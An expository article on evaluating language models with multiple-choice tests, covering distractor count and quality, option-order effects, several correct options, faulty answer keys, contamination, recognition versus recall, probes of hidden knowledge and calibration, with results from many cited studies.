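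On average, each of model N's three distractors outranks the correct option on one question in five. Adding six distractors that outrank it equally often would raise N's mean rank from 1.6 to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, although N would be no worse at telling the correct option from a distractor.

### More options on the same questions

Two published tests with different numbers of options usually differ in other ways too. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and its predecessor MMLU has four, but Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) point out in *Rigel-Ladon* that MMLU-Pro's questions are also harder. They tested the decision model Laya on the same questions with 2 to 35 options. For each question, they shuffled the distractors once and added them in that order, so every longer list contained all the shorter ones. They tested both the released version of Laya and a version they had trained further. The questions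 came from four collections and involved sorting messages, such as support tickets, by topic.

Accuracy fell in a regular way. The log-odds of a right answer, which is the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of distractors:

log(right / wrong) = a − c × log(K − 1)

If all distractors were equally strong and didn't affect each other, each would take the same share from the correct option, and the slope c would be 1. The fitted slopes were between 0.68 and 0.88. Suppose a model gets 95% right with two options, which is odds of 19 to 1. With a slope of 0.75, it would get 89% right with four options and 79% with ten. With a slope of 1, it would get 68% right with ten.

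The slope is probably below 1 because a few confusable distractors cause most of the errors. Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to choose between the correct option and one distractor at a time. The strength of the best distractor was a better predictor of errors on the full list than the number of distractors that beat the correct option.

A line fitted on two to six options predicted accuracy on 7 to 12 options within 0.6 percentage points on average, and on 16 to 24 options within 1.2. It failed on a mixed collection of 35 labels, where it predicted 69% accuracy for the retrained model, which scored 54%. The study covers one model family, and another language model wrote and labelled all the texts. The study also drew distractors at random, whereas real lists often contain near-synonyms.

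The study doesn't report mean rank, but one of its experiments gives a minimum for second-choice accuracy. With twelve topics to choose from, the released model was right on 74% of the questions, and its top two options included the correct one on at least 90%. When its first choice was wrong, its second was therefore right at least roughly 60% of the time, against 9% by chance. When the researchers gave it only its top two options and asked again, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with an interval that included zero, so removing the other ten options did not clearly help it choose between those two.

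Calibration changed with the number of options too. On the same topics, the released model had 91% confidence and 95% accuracy with two options, 84% and 90% with four, and 95% and 74% with twelve. It was therefore slightly underconfident with two or four options, but overconfident by more than 20 points with twelve. Much of this change comes from Laya's software, which divides the scores by a temperature of 1.91 for two options but 0.5 for eleven or more. The retrained model, which used the same temperature for any number of options, was overconfident by only 1.7 points with twelve.

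Other models lose accuracy at different rates. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, models had to find the one misspelled sentence among 4 to 100 Korean sentences. In the harder version of the test, increasing the number of sentences from 4 to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 98.8% to 85.7% and EXAONE-4.0-32B's from 81% to 14%. The accuracies at these two sizes imply slopes between about 0.5 and 1.1 for the five models, so Laya's narrower range doesn't hold for models in general.

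Even with easy distractors, EXAONE's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 71% when the number of options rose to 100. If each distractor had kept the same small, independent chance of beating the correct option, accuracy would have been about 95%, so comparing so many sentences at once must have caused additional errors. Tests with padded texts suggested that length alone was not the main cause.

Adding options doesn't always change a model's score. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared lists of 5 and 11 options. GPT-4o and the Llama models showed no significant difference on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but every model showed one on the reasoning tasks of bAbI. Extra options are less likely to affect a model that can calculate the answer before reading the list.

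### When an added option changes the odds between the others

Treating an option's probability as a property of that option assumes that the odds between any two options stay the same when a third is added. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds if every option has a fixed strength and its probability is its share of the total strength. For example, if a model gives two options probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and a new option takes a tenth of the total probability, the first two become 0.45 and 0.36, and their ratio is still 1.25.

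The assumption fails with near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when "dog" and "cat" are equally likely. If "feline" joins the list with the same strength as "cat", fixed strengths give each word a probability of one third. But half of people still prefer dogs, so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" share the other half.

The difference can move the correct option up or down in the ranking. On the questions N gets wrong, it gives 0.50 to a distractor and 0.40 to the correct option. Suppose the evaluator adds a paraphrase of that distractor.

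| | Original list | Paraphrase splits the distractor's share | Paraphrase has the same fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading distractor | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Its paraphrase | – | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Correct option | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Rank of the correct option | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Brier score | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.762 |

In the last column, both versions of the distractor are ahead of the correct option, so the correct option has rank 3. This change could therefore raise N's top-1 accuracy or leave it the same, and could improve or worsen its mean rank, even though N's knowledge hasn't changed.

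In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the assumption on Jev with 299,463 calls. They gave Jev customer requests and news items to classify, first with only the correct label and its strongest rival, then with a third label added. They analysed the questions on which both original labels had a probability of at least 5%, about a quarter of the total.

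Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels by more than those odds varied across identical calls. On the customer requests, adding an unrelated news topic typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, although the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label typically changed them by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7. For Jev, the paraphrase acted as a partial substitute for the wrong label. The correct label kept almost all its probability, going from 0.656 to 0.640, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability.

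The changes grew as the list got longer, reaching a typical factor of 2.8 with 255 options when the added labels were unrelated. According to Rajput and colleagues, a change of about that size can move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere between 0.46 and 0.86. First choices were more stable. Adding one label that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's first choice on 5% to 6% of the banking questions, and accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4% with 255 options.

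Khan and colleagues found the same contrast in Laya. They used its choices between the correct option and each distractor to predict its results on full lists. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probability of the correct option was off by 9 to 23 points on average. First choices carry over from one list to another better than the probabilities that calibration error and the Brier score depend on. A confidence threshold chosen on one list may not work on a longer one.

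Scoring each option separately avoids the problem but can lower accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label, adding labels had almost no effect on the ratios between the answers. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Comparing the options seems to help Jev find the right one, but it also makes its probabilities depend on the list.

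### Weak distractors

A distractor that nobody would choose adds an option without making the question harder. A model that knows nothing about the subject of a four-option question can still recognise absurd options, give them zero probability and guess evenly among the rest.

| Absurd distractors | Top-1 accuracy | Top-2 accuracy | Second-choice accuracy on errors | Mean rank | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
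| None | 25% | 50% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.750 |
| One | 33% | 67% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.667 |
| Two | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 0.500 |

With two absurd distractors, this model does better than N on top-1 accuracy, mean rank and the Brier score, and both score 100% on the other two measures. This model's ECE is 0 in every row. It has partial knowledge in the literal sense, since it gives the correct option a higher probability than some wrong ones, but that knowledge may have nothing to do with the subject of the test.

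Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, show how much the choice of distractors can raise a score. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks, keeping the questions and correct answers but replacing the distractors with names of unrelated cities. The models' average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU and from 73.3% to 98.5% on HellaSwag, which asks how a short text continues.

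Distractors can also be weak because they look wrong even without the question. When Song and Park hid the question and showed only the original options, the models still got 58% right on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. Evidently, many of HellaSwag's distractors have this weakness.

Designers of tests for people often require each distractor to attract at least about 5% of test-takers, unless more than 90% answer correctly. An evaluator could apply a similar rule to the choices of many language models and count only the distractors that pass when calculating chance accuracy. The group of models must be varied, because a strong model may reject a good distractor that misleads weaker ones.

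Song and Park also tried to judge distractors from one model's probabilities. They removed the model's first choice, rescaled the rest and measured how evenly the remaining probability was spread. The score is 0 if one option has all of it and 1 if the options share it equally. Model N would score 0.58 and model S almost 1. N's second choice could stand out because N has partial knowledge or because the other two options are absurd, and the measure doesn't distinguish these cases. For single questions, scores from different models were almost uncorrelated, so Song and Park use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

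### What the choice of distractor reveals

Good distractors also make wrong answers informative. If weak models tend to choose one distractor and stronger models another, a wrong answer is evidence of ability. The statistical model that Fei and colleagues fitted to the answers of 189 language models uses this evidence. Its main part gives each option a score:

score of an option = s × (a × ability + c + position preference)

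Each option has its own basic appeal c and a parameter a that determines whether that appeal grows or shrinks with ability. Each language model has its own ability, sharpness s and preference for each position in the list. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the predicted probabilities. When a question is hard for a language model, the formula gives more weight to a separate pattern of guessing by position.

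The formula can therefore separate differences in ability from differences in sharpness, like that between N and C, and from a habit of choosing A whatever the question.

Knowing which distractor a language model chose increased information by 101% on average, and the gain was positive on all 14 benchmarks. Newer benchmarks tended to have more distractors that were the most likely answer at some level of ability, and many had more than one per question. The statistical model also predicted which option a language model would choose on questions left out of the fitting. It was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method based only on right and wrong answers.

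The ranking of language models from only 41 well-chosen questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the whole collection, based on how many pairs of models were in the same order in both. However, the statistical model gives each language model a single ability, so it can't represent one that is strong in law and weak in chemistry. Such a language model's wrong answers may also mean something different in each subject.

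### The order of the options

A test usually presents each question's options in one order, but a model may choose a different option if the order changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. They tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's chosen option changes between rotations. They also measured how much accuracy varies with the position of the correct option.

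| MMLU, one direct answer | Accuracy | Flip rate | Spread of accuracy across positions (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |

Haiku was almost equally accurate wherever the correct option stood, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions when the options were reordered. A model can favour A on some questions and D on others, and these effects cancel out in the average. Reasoning before answering reduced the spread in Llama's accuracy across positions from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the share of questions on which it changed its answer stayed almost the same, at 53.3%. Some of these changes may come from random variation in the online services rather than from the order of the options.

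Reducing order effects did not reliably raise accuracy. When GPT-4.1 mini first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, its flip rate on MMLU fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, but its accuracy hardly changed. When a program matched the written answer to an option by comparing the texts, the order had no effect, but accuracy fell to 46.7%.

Scoring the options one at a time also removes the effect of their order, but Hanna and Feng found that it raised accuracy in only three of eight comparisons. For Llama on MMLU, 21% of the results depended on how the program broke ties. The method also doesn't work for options such as "all of the above", which make no sense without the rest of the list.

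The usual remedy is to ask the question with its options in several orders and combine the answers. A majority vote over all rotations of the options raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 61.9%, and the other three models gained one point or less. Khan and colleagues averaged Laya's probabilities over up to ten orders and gained at most 2.2 points, and the intervals included zero.

Averaging a model's probabilities over different option orders can change the probability measures much more than accuracy. Suppose a model like C gives 0.97 to whichever of two options comes first and 0.03 to the other, and one of them is correct. Its Brier score is 0.002 in one order and 1.882 in the other, which averages to 0.942. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.50 to each option and a Brier score of 0.50. Confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.50, and the correct option's rank becomes 1.5.

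When a model's probabilities are averaged over several option orders, the Brier score of the average can never be worse than the average of the separate Brier scores, because variation between orders adds to the squared error. Calibration error can get worse, since averaging usually lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but can hurt an underconfident one. The averaged scores also apply to a procedure that calls the model several times per question. Someone who will ask each question only once needs the scores for a single order, ideally with the options shuffled separately for each question.

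Long lists can make position effects much stronger. In the harder version of the test with 100 Korean sentences, HyperCLOVAX-Think, a Korean model, chose one of the first ten sentences more than 60% of the time, although the correct one was among them only about 10% of the time. Position also affects commercial decision models. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* moved the correct tool from first to tenth place in a list of tools, and GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 80% to 67%, while Jev's rose from 78% to 80%.

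### Several correct options

The measures described so far assume that exactly one option is correct. If two are correct, a model has to divide its probability between them, and an even split is sensible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested whether decision models do this by giving Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna lists of five copies of a correct option. The copies differed only in position and a random label, so each should have received a probability of 0.20.

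The average difference between the highest and lowest of the five copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for Luna, depending on the dataset. The preferences were systematic, although random variation alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest of five numbers. d1 chose the first copy in at least 97% of its answers and Luna in at least 76%. Jev preferred the first copy on one dataset and the last on another.

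Scores also differed widely between correct options with different content. One question asked which of two tennis players is older, and the list contained two passages, each giving one player's date of birth. Both passages are needed to answer the question, but Jev gave one 0.93 and the other 0.07. Across three datasets, the average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct options was 55 to 74 points. Real differences in relevance may explain some of this gap, but they can't explain the results with identical copies.

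How much an uneven split matters depends on how the evaluator scores the question. Suppose two options are equally good and a model divides all its probability between them, either evenly or as Jev did. The answer key may list only one of them, with each equally likely to be listed, or it may accept both. If it accepts both, the Brier score below treats them as a single outcome and adds their probabilities.

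| | Even split (0.50, 0.50) | Uneven split (0.93, 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| One option in the key: top-1 accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| One option in the key: mean rank | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One option in the key: ECE | 0 | 0.43 |
| One option in the key: Brier score | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Both accepted: top-1 accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Both accepted: ECE | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Both accepted: Brier score | 0 | 0 |

If the answer key accepts only one option, the model seems to have partial knowledge, although it has ruled out every distractor and no further knowledge could improve its accuracy. Accepting both options fixes the ranks but reverses the ECE. The even split now looks badly underconfident, because the model has only 0.50 confidence in a first choice that is always right. Using the sum of both probabilities as confidence would bring the ECE to 0 for either split.

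Adding the probabilities works when any correct option is acceptable, but not when the model must find all of them, as in the tennis question, because the sum doesn't show whether it found both. If the evaluator instead counts both options as 1 in the Brier formula, even the best possible answer scores 0.50, since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Selecting every option whose probability is above a threshold also recovers the full set of correct options poorly. The decision models ranked every correct option above every distractor in 52% to 85% of the lists, but even with the best threshold for each dataset, they selected exactly the right set in only 34% to 64%. Those thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, far too low to mean that an option is probably correct.

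Separate yes/no questions let several options have a high probability at once, but models identified the exact set of correct options less often with them in eight of nine comparisons. The answers to these questions also looked better calibrated than they were. Their ECE was 3 to 9 points overall, but 8 to 18 points without the answers given a probability below 0.1, most of which concerned obvious distractors. To measure only the ordering, an evaluator can pair each correct option with each distractor and report the share of pairs in which the correct option ranks higher. This share doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among the correct options.

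## When the scores mislead about what a model knows

An evaluator who sees that a model usually ranks the correct option first or second may conclude that it at least partly knows the answers. This inference has four premises:

1. The option marked correct in the answer key is correct.
2. The model ranks it highly because of what the question asks.
3. The model draws on information about the subject, as opposed to a memory of the test item.
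4. Being able to favour an answer in a list amounts to partly knowing it.

All four measures use only the answer key and the model's scores for the options, so none of them can show that a premise is false, and each premise has to be tested with its own control.

### Success without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC's school science questions, where chance is about 25%.

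The models also wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers sorted 180 of these texts by strategy. In some, the models relied on cues unrelated to the subject. In one case, a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. Another question asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle could be used to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but only because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

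More often, the models recalled facts about the options or guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% where it chose wrongly. Reconstructing a question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a model that scores well without seeing the question may still have partial knowledge. The models' written reasoning passed three consistency checks, but it is only weak evidence of how they chose.

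Removing the question also works as a control for ranks. Suppose a model ranks 80% of the distractors below the correct option when it sees the question and 65% when it sees only the options, where chance is 50%. Reading the question then adds 15 points. The other 15 points above chance could come from the options alone, and the evaluator has to look at individual questions to decide whether the model used knowledge or a cue.

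*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* uses a related control, pairing the options with the wrong question. This detects models that simply prefer common answers, because they would still beat chance. In the paper's training set, 64.5% of questions share their correct answer with at least one other question. With a stronger model, this control can miss a cue because the model may choose whichever option best fits the wrong question. Leaving the question out avoids this problem.

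### Help from the options

Ruling out distractors is often a sign of partial knowledge, as when a chess novice recognises an illegal move. But a list of options can also make up for knowledge the model lacks.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same calculation problems with and without answer options. Without options, any answer within 20% of the right value counted as correct. Accuracy was still 12 to 27 points higher with options, after correcting for chance and removing questions with faulty answer keys. On many problems, the model made the same large error in both formats, but when it had options, it then chose the nearest listed value.

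Suppose the right answer is 35 and the options are 12, 35, 90 and 200. A model that calculates 55 is off by more than half, but 35 is still the closest option, so the model ranks it first. Top-1 accuracy then gives full credit for only a rough idea of the answer's size.

A model can also work backwards from the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether they saw options and when they could reason. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance without options as long as the models reasoned only before seeing the options. An evaluator can therefore let the model reason about the question before revealing the options. Probabilities read after reasoning tend to be extreme, so the evaluator should average them over several runs.

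### Memorised test items

Public test questions often end up in training data. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading benchmark. A model that has memorised a question may rank the correct answer first and still fail a new question about the same fact.

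Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to separate memory from reasoning by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model can't find this answer by associating it with the question, so it has to reject every other option. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on the public MMLU benchmark and 50% on a private university entrance exam.

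The larger loss on the public test may be a sign of contamination, but most of the loss must have another cause, because the models also lost half their accuracy on questions that had never been published. Translation made little difference. Averaged over the published results, the loss on MMLU was 57% in the original English and 58% in Spanish. If the models had been relying on memory of the exact English wording, the loss should have been larger in English.

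A more direct control is to test the model on questions written after its training that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Lower accuracy or a worse mean rank on the new questions suggests contamination. Second-choice accuracy on errors is probably less affected by contamination, because a model usually ranks a well-memorised answer first, and this measure excludes questions the model answers correctly.

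### Recognising and producing an answer

A model may know enough about a subject to favour the correct option but be unable to produce that answer without a list. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news, both with five answer options and without any. They got 86.9% right with the options and 70% to 71% without. Some of this difference is due to guessing. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance and dividing by the remaining 80% gives a corrected multiple-choice score of 83.6%, which leaves a gap of about 13 points.

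*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of whether models know who wrote academic papers, calculates a chance-corrected gap and measures how often a model picks the right authors on papers where it failed to name them. With four options, guessing alone would make this rate 25%, so only the part above 25% is evidence of recognition.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Benchmark Illusion* that a model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still select it from a list of options. They pruned Qwen3-8B, removing half of its weights to reduce the resources needed to run it, and looked at questions it had answered correctly in both formats before pruning. The pruned model could still select the answer but no longer produce it on 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

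On these questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, compared with 17 on questions that the unpruned model had already failed. So even without a list of options, the pruned model usually ranked the answers it only recognised near the top.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a list of options helps only by showing what kind of answer to give. In one comparison, the model's accuracy was 46.9% without a list, 42.2% with a list of three distractors, and 75.8% when the correct answer was added to that list. If the model had guessed among the four options on every question it couldn't answer without a list, its accuracy would have been only about 60%.

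A small hint can also turn a near miss into a correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected about two thirds of the errors where that token had ranked second to fifth, but less than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand. A high rank is therefore a fairly good sign that a model can complete the answer.

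The hint also reveals part of the answer. Someone who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models a correct and an incorrect start for the same question. Both starts belonged to the same type of answer, the model had given them similar probabilities, and the correct one was not among its leading candidates. The models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They distinguished some correct starts from incorrect ones, but rarely produced the correct start without help because they were usually even more confident in their own wrong start.

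Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same gap in larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

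The definitions account for part of this difference. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it must answer all four recall questions correctly to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 95% chance of success on each task and question, it would encode 99.8% of the facts and know only 81%. The definitions don't explain other results. Most models did worse on reversed questions, such as which band played its first concert at a given club instead of where the band first played. When the questions had multiple-choice options, none of the 13 models did worse on the reversed ones.

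Whether recognising the correct option is enough depends on how people will use the model. Recognition counts as partial knowledge under the definition used here, because the model favours the correct option over some wrong ones. It is enough for a program that chooses from a fixed list, but Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. For most other uses, the evaluator should also test the model without options.

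### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key has an error, a model that chooses the correct option is marked wrong, and if it ranks the key's option second, its answer looks like a near miss. MMLU contains such questions. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber reproduce one that asks for the number of energy levels of a manganese nuclide and has no correct option.

A few faulty questions can distort the results of a strong model. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and the model ranks the correct option first and the key's option second on all 30. On the other 970 questions, the model makes 48 errors, and its second choice is correct on 16 of them, as expected by chance. The evaluator records 78 errors and 46 correct second choices, so second-choice accuracy on errors appears to be 59% instead of 33%.

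The 30 questions also distort the other measures. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.97 and its second 0.03, as model C does, each of these questions has a Brier score of 1.88. Together they add 0.056 to the average Brier score and make the model look more overconfident than it is.

The evaluator can look for faulty questions among those where several strong models confidently choose the same "wrong" option, and have an expert check them. The models' agreement doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because they may share a misconception. The expert should also check a sample of questions that the models got "right", since correcting only the ones they got "wrong" can only raise their scores.

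### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A low rank for the correct answer doesn't prove ignorance either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contain more factual knowledge than their output reveals. They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When only one answer is correct, this is the share of distractors ranked below it. The definition works with any scoring method, so it can be used to compare scores based on a model's output with scores based on its internal computations.

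They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

Three of the scores used the model's output: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The fourth came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output). Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

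One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Score | Highest-scored answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
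| Probability of calling it correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe ordered more pairs correctly than the best output-based score for every model and type of question. The share it ordered correctly was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The best output-based score was always the probability that the model would call an answer correct, so these models too were better at recognising answers than at producing them.

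On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who relied on repeated sampling would conclude that the model didn't know these answers. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which excluded questions where the model had produced another wording of the correct answer or gave the correct answer a probability of 1% or more.

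This knowledge is hard to use in practice. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

### What a probe shows

Because the probe is trained, its success could reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe can't have memorised the answers. It must rank the answers to a new question using information from the model's hidden states, but that information need not be about which answer is true.

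The 9% result is evidence that the probe learned more than how to recognise answers the model is likely to write, because a probe that had learned only this would give a low score to an answer the model never writes. Training could have taught the probe to recognise likely answers, since the correct examples were the model's own preferred answers and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling.

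It might also have learned to tell real names from invented ones. The added correct answers came from a database, while the model produced the wrong answers and may have made some of them up. Adding real but wrong names, such as the correct answers to other questions of the same type, would test this.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model gives a wrong answer based on a strong association, its internal processing can be almost the same as when it correctly recalls a fact. Hidden states would then mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it compares answers to the same question. In the bus example, the strong link between B58 and BMW didn't mislead the probe, but one example can't show how often that happens.

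The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible output-based score, but they could test only three. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a different prompt would bring out.

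The study therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about the correct answer that these three scores miss. Whether the model knows the answer is partly a matter of definition. People on the verge of remembering a name know it in some sense, even though they can't say it. But tree rings also contain information about past droughts, and only someone who has learned to read them knows about the droughts. The case for calling the information the model's own knowledge is stronger when the model can also use it without a probe, for example after reasoning or with a better prompt.

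A model may also be trained to withhold answers that it knows, in which case its output understates its knowledge for a different reason.

### "None of the above"

Multiple-choice scores can also understate what a model knows when the correct answer is "None of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions where this option made sense. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, accuracy fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, dropped from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a distractor, the models' scores stayed close to their original scores.

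A model can answer an ordinary question by choosing the most likely option, even if it gives that option a low probability, but to choose "None of the above" correctly it must reject every other option. On the questions that model N gets right, it gives the correct option a probability of 0.50 and the leading distractor 0.40. If the evaluator removes the correct option and N rescales the rest to sum to 1, the distractor rises to 0.80. To avoid choosing the distractor, N would have to give "None of the above" a high probability.

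*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this explanation. Apart from two versions of GPT-4o, no model it tested got more than 48.5% right when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. In Tam and colleagues' results, accuracy fell much less in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't listed, than in business ethics.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues made almost the same change but interpreted the drop in accuracy as a sign that the models rely on memory. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but tends not to reject every option. Asking the same question without options would help, because a model that produces the missing answer clearly has the knowledge.

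Further training provides some evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples with "None of the above", and its accuracy when this was the correct answer rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, so it hadn't simply learned more facts. But when "None of the above" was a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement came from choosing that option more readily.

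The probabilities barely reflect the problem. GPT-4o mini's confidence was only 0.03 lower on average when "None of the above" was correct. These tests used models from early 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models among them lost less accuracy. In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' English version of MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

### Knowing a fact and knowing how reliable one's answer is

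Someone may know few capital cities and still know that about half of their guesses are right. Ranks measure something closer to their knowledge of geography, while calibration is sometimes treated as a measure of how well they know their own reliability.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) describes a well-calibrated model as "self-aware" and uses a version of expected calibration error to measure a model's awareness of its own knowledge. Across 16 small language models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, but models trained to fill in gaps in a text were often poorly calibrated even when their accuracy was competitive.

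Good calibration is arguably a form of knowledge. If a model gives answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them should be right, and an evaluator can test this on new questions. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy across many subjects has information about itself that a list of its answers doesn't contain. That information can help a user decide when to check an answer.

The main objection is that good calibration can require very little information. Model S needs only its average accuracy to be well calibrated, and model C would seem to gain self-knowledge if it were simply given an easier test. An evaluator can also improve a model's calibration by fitting a temperature, but the information about the model's reliability then comes from the evaluator's labelled questions.

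Kissling and colleagues' results also depend on how they measured the model's confidence. For OPT-6.7B, the calibration error was 0.154 with one wording of each statement and 0.024 with five wordings combined. In one of their methods, the model gave no answer if the five wordings didn't produce enough agreement, and they counted these cases as zero calibration error. A model could therefore appear well calibrated partly because its answers were inconsistent.

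Calibration is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge when the model's confidence also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and when both properties hold on new subjects without correction. Even then, good calibration is little evidence of how much the model knows about the subject. For example, S is better calibrated than N but knows less.
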